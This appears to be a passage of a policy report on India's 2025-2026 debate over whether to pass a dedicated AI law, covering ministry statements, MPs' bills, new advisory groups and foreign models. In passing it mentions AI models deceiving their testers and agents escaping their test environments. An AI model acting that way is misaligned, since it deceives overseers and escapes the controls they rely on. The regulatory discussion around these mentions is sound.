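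*India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) lists the paper's planned subjects as safety, a human-first approach, skills, inclusion and limits on harm. Training workers is worthwhile, but it does not need an AI act. The ministry's two most senior figures had also described the law's purpose differently. Vaishnaw gave deepfakes as a leading reason for regulation, whereas Krishnan had used them in July as an example of what existing law could handle.

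Vaishnaw went further on 23 October, saying that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" and that India should have a law, Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported. He now expected the consultation paper in the "coming weeks". EconoTimes noted that he did not explain what had prompted the change or set out any draft obligations. He said that humans should oversee AI systems and urged the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on common principles for evaluating the technology.

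The month he had promised ended on 8 November. On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that MeitY blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, at a time of global concern about AI and encryption. That is a plausible reason to rewrite parts of the paper but a poor one to hold it back indefinitely, because advanced models will have changed again before any new draft is ready. The ministry also needs less certainty for a consultation paper than for a bill, so it could publish its questions on liability, hiring and deepfakes now and issue a supplement on advanced models later.

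### Bills from individual MPs

MPs outside the government can propose their own laws, known as private members' bills. In December 2025 Shrikant Shinde introduced one that would require people to get the consent of anyone they depict in a deepfake. This would address the main legal gap in the case of the schoolteacher, whose fake bribery video was neither sexual nor fraudulent. Bharti Pardhi introduced another bill that would create an ethics committee for AI, with fines of up to ₹50 million.

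Nadkarni describes three more from the July and August 2026 session, all on children's safety online. Baijayant Panda wanted to require parental authorisation before a child under 13 could open a social media or gaming account. Manish Tewari wanted platforms to design their services to reduce risks to children. Kartikeya Sharma, who sat on the parliamentary committee that had suggested age limits, wanted protective default settings and restrictions on young people's use of social media at night.

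Nadkarni does not expect Parliament to take up any of the three bills. Parliament last passed a private member's bill in 1970, so these matter mainly as a record of MPs' concerns. MPs seem to worry more about children and deepfakes than about loans, hiring or medical mistakes.

### What became of the action plan

The government has delivered only part of what the drafting committee wanted in the short term.

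| Short-term item | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A group to coordinate AI policy | Created in April, with a different chair and membership |
| A committee of experts to advise it | Created |
| A review of gaps in the law | Assigned to the new group; apparently no published findings |
| Clear liability along the chain from developer to user | Unsettled |
| A master circular listing the regulations that already apply | Apparently unpublished |

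The new AI governance group only loosely follows the Guidelines' institutional recommendations, although KNN India's *MeitY Sets Up AI Governance And Economic Group* (2026) treats it as carrying them out. The drafting committee wanted a small body that included regulators, under the Principal Scientific Adviser. MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) instead makes the IT minister the chairperson and the Principal Scientific Adviser an ordinary member. The other members include the Chief Economic Adviser, the head of the government think tank NITI Aayog, the secretaries of four departments and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat. Neither the RBI nor SEBI has a seat, although the group is supposed to coordinate policy across sectoral regulators.

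Having the minister in charge could help because, unlike a scientific adviser, he can take a proposal to cabinet. But much of the group's work concerns economic planning. Its tasks include estimating which jobs AI will affect and sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", based partly on whether the legal framework is ready. The group also has no statutory powers, so the logistics company in Nagpur could keep using its shortlisting tool even if the group put automated hiring in the "defer" category.

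MeitY also set up the expert committee, which Digital India's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) describes as a standing body that advises the group on technical, policy and strategic questions. The government also obtained some voluntary commitments from companies at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where participating organisations promised more openness about how people use AI and better testing in many languages. The government would not have learned from these commitments whether a model could attack a power network.

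The missing master circular and legal review matter more than the two new committees. A few officials could compile the circular in perhaps several months, without a vote in Parliament, and start-ups and victims could use it to find out which rules apply. The legal review is even more important, because the committee argued for relying on existing law on the assumption that the government would find and close the gaps. The group's terms of reference again listed "regulatory gaps" as a subject for study, more than a year after an official subcommittee published its analysis of them.

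### The case for enforcing existing laws

Supporters of existing law argue that a harm is much the same whether or not a computer caused it. Krishnan took roughly this view in December 2025, and Krishnamurthy takes it on liability. The American judge Frank Easterbrook made a well-known version of this argument about the internet in 1996. Courts decide cases about the sale of horses and about people kicked by horses, he wrote, but collecting these cases into a "law of the horse" teaches little. General rules of contract and negligence settle such cases, and lawyers who understand those rules can apply them to something new.

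The argument works for lending because the RBI can stop a bank from issuing loans whether a clerk or a model made the bad decisions. It also suggests that the government could get quick results by appointing members to the Data Protection Board, which would help the Kochi nurse more than an AI bill at the committee stage.

Companies generally prefer existing laws to new ones, but industry groups objected when MeitY proposed bringing the main data protection duties forward by six months. Companies can reasonably want time to prepare, but they can hardly oppose a new act on the grounds that existing laws are enough while also asking the government to delay those laws.

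Better enforcement cannot help where the law imposes no duty. An inspector with unlimited time could not punish the Nagpur company for rejecting Muslim applicants because of their religion, since no general act forbids it. Even with twice the staff, CERT-In would have no clear right to an American developer's worrying test results.

### The case for amending one act at a time

The drafting committee preferred to fix such gaps by amending the relevant act. The Government of India's Economic Survey, published in January 2026, similarly favoured sector-specific approaches "under a single vision".

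The February 2026 amendment to the IT Rules, which took effect about four months after the first draft, is the best evidence for this method. MeitY could move quickly because it already had the power to make rules for intermediaries, but that power does not extend to the people who make deepfakes.

Closing the other gaps needs different acts, and different departments are in charge of them.

| Gap | Act to amend | Department in charge | Does it have a seat on AIGEG? |
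|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a chatbot's owner has safe harbour | IT Act | MeitY | Yes |
| Whether software is a product | Consumer Protection Act | Department of Consumer Affairs | No |
| Whether developers may train on copyrighted works | Copyright Act | DPIIT | No |
| Whether a hiring tool can discriminate through its effects | Code on Wages, for women | Ministry of Labour and Employment | No |

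Several of these amendments, such as adding software to the definition of a product, could be short. But the Department of Consumer Affairs has plenty of other work and is unlikely to prioritise a case like a missed tumour in Jaipur. A coordinating group is meant to solve this problem of competing priorities, but three of the four departments in the table are not on it.

Progress on larger amendments has been discouraging. Hindustan Times reported that DPIIT's second copyright paper had still not appeared in October. In December 2025, *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled* (Singh, 2025) described the proposed replacement for the IT Act, the Digital India Act, as stalled. Three months later, after the home ministry had told it that drafting was under way, the parliamentary committee hoped that Parliament would soon pass the act.

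### The case for a dedicated law

A dedicated act could do some things that amendments do badly. It could impose duties that apply before anyone is hurt, such as testing a model or reporting that it had deceived its testers. It could bind developers directly, whereas most existing duties fall on platforms, banks or hospitals. It could also give the AI Safety Institute a legal right to the information it needs.

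Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, answered Easterbrook in 1999 by arguing that software regulates behaviour, because its design determines what people can do. The Internet Freedom Foundation's demand for compulsory testing after the Grok affair rests on a similar idea. The ordinary rules about publishing obscene pictures do not require such testing.

Digital rights groups also want legislation to limit the government's power. MeitY has often acted on AI through letters, advisories and threats to remove safe harbour. Nadkarni notes that the ministry's dispute with WhatsApp over usernames made people ask whether it was using safe harbour to approve products before launch. An act could spell out when officials may delay a product, what reasons they must give and where the company can appeal. It could equally give officials a wide power with few safeguards, like the existing power to exempt public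 bodies from the DPDP Act.

The hardest drafting problem is defining AI. If Parliament passed strict rules for machine-learning systems that decide loans, the Surat tailor's bank could replace its model with a simple scorecard that deducts 40 points for his postal district. He would lose the loan for the same reason, and the act would not apply. A definition wide enough to cover the scorecard would also cover thousands of harmless spreadsheets. The RBI avoided this problem in its guidance by covering every model, whether or not it uses AI, but that works only because the RBI supervises a limited number of firms.

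Duplication is a related worry. A bank's lending model could end up under the RBI, the Data Protection Board and a new AI authority, each with its own testing standard. Parliament could exempt firms whose own regulator already has equivalent rules. The bank would then not have to test the same model three times, but the single act would lose some of its benefit.

A dedicated AI law could also take years to come into force. A government committee published a white paper on data protection in November 2017. The government withdrew its first bill in 2022, Parliament passed a new one in August 2023, and the main duties start in May 2027. If a white paper on AI came out in January 2027 and the law took as long, companies would have to comply from the middle of 2036. The data protection law was unusually slow. By contrast, both houses passed MeitY's ban on online money games within two days of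 its introduction in August 2025. The MPs who asked for an AI act would have almost no chance to scrutinise one passed that quickly.

These difficulties apply most to an act that tries to cover every use of AI. An act covering only the developers of the most powerful models would apply to far fewer companies and overlap less with existing regulators, but it would not help the tailor, the nurse or the Nagpur applicants.

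### What other countries have done

Four other jurisdictions show how much the phrase "dedicated AI law" can cover.

| Jurisdiction | Dedicated law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, 2024 | Bans some uses, sets detailed duties for high-risk systems and regulates general-purpose models |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Requires labels on generative AI and safeguards for "high-impact" uses, with fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
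| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Sets up a national strategy and lets the government investigate and advise companies, without fines |
| United Kingdom | None | Leaves AI to existing regulators, with a state institute that tests advanced models |

The EU's act would help the Nagpur applicants more than any current Indian law, because it treats hiring tools as high-risk and requires their developers to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, because companies and standards bodies were not ready. The EU also still relies on other laws for compensation. The Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, so a European patient in the same position as the one in Jaipur would sue under product liability or national law.

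South Korea passed a broad act but promised not to fine companies for at least the first year. The highest fine is small for a large developer. Even so, the act covers hiring and loan decisions and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. India would find that requirement useful, since CERT-In has had trouble with VPN companies that have no Indian office.

Japan is perhaps the most useful comparison for India, because its AI act leaves most harms to existing law. The act lets officials investigate an incident and advise the company involved, but not fine it. If India copied this model, Vaishnaw could say he had delivered an AI law, but the Pune accountant would be no better able to sue a chatbot's owner. India would, however, gain a legal basis for investigating incidents, which its AI Safety Institute lacks.

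The UK's approach is the closest to the one India took in 2025. In 2023 the UK government published AI principles and left existing regulators to enforce them. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, then repeatedly delayed them. India may face similar delays, since ministers find it easier to announce that advanced models need a law than to decide what it should require.

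A law can allow for changes in the technology it regulates. The EU's act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can change that figure without a new act. An Indian act could likewise set duties such as testing and reporting, and let the government update by rule which models they apply to. MeitY would then have less reason to wait for advanced models to stabilise before it consults.

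### Whether the 2025 approach failed

The drafting committee chose to rely on existing law based on the "current assessment of risks", and it left room for new statutes as new risks and capabilities emerged. Krishnan's remarks in July and Vaishnaw's talk of a threshold both fit that plan, so the government's change of position does not prove that the original choice was a mistake.

Their claim is most convincing for advanced models. Anthropic announced Mythos five months after the Guidelines came out, and AI agents escaped from their test environments that summer. Indian law contains no general power to require tests before release. The committee had allowed for new laws where existing ones fail to cover a new risk, as they do here.

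The timing does not show that Mythos changed the government's mind. MeitY set up the new group six days after the announcement, so it must have been planning the group before then, and the parliamentary committee had already asked for legislation to be explored. Vaishnaw has not said which risks crossed the threshold or how he measured them. The incident database meant to supply the evidence is not yet working. If deepfakes are the main reason, his case for a law is weaker, because MeitY knew about them in 2025 and tightened the rules in February.

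The gaps in hiring, product liability and copyright, by contrast, already existed when the committee wrote the Guidelines, and identifying them did not require a new model. The committee recommended reviewing and amending the law, but the government has mostly not done so. This failure to carry out the approach makes it hard to say how well it would have worked.

The government could not publish a list of existing rules within a year. Writing a new act, staffing an authority to enforce it and coordinating that authority with the RBI and SEBI will be harder. MeitY could start by publishing the legal review with the consultation paper, so that people who want to comment know which gaps the government thinks need an AI act and which it could close by amending a single definition.
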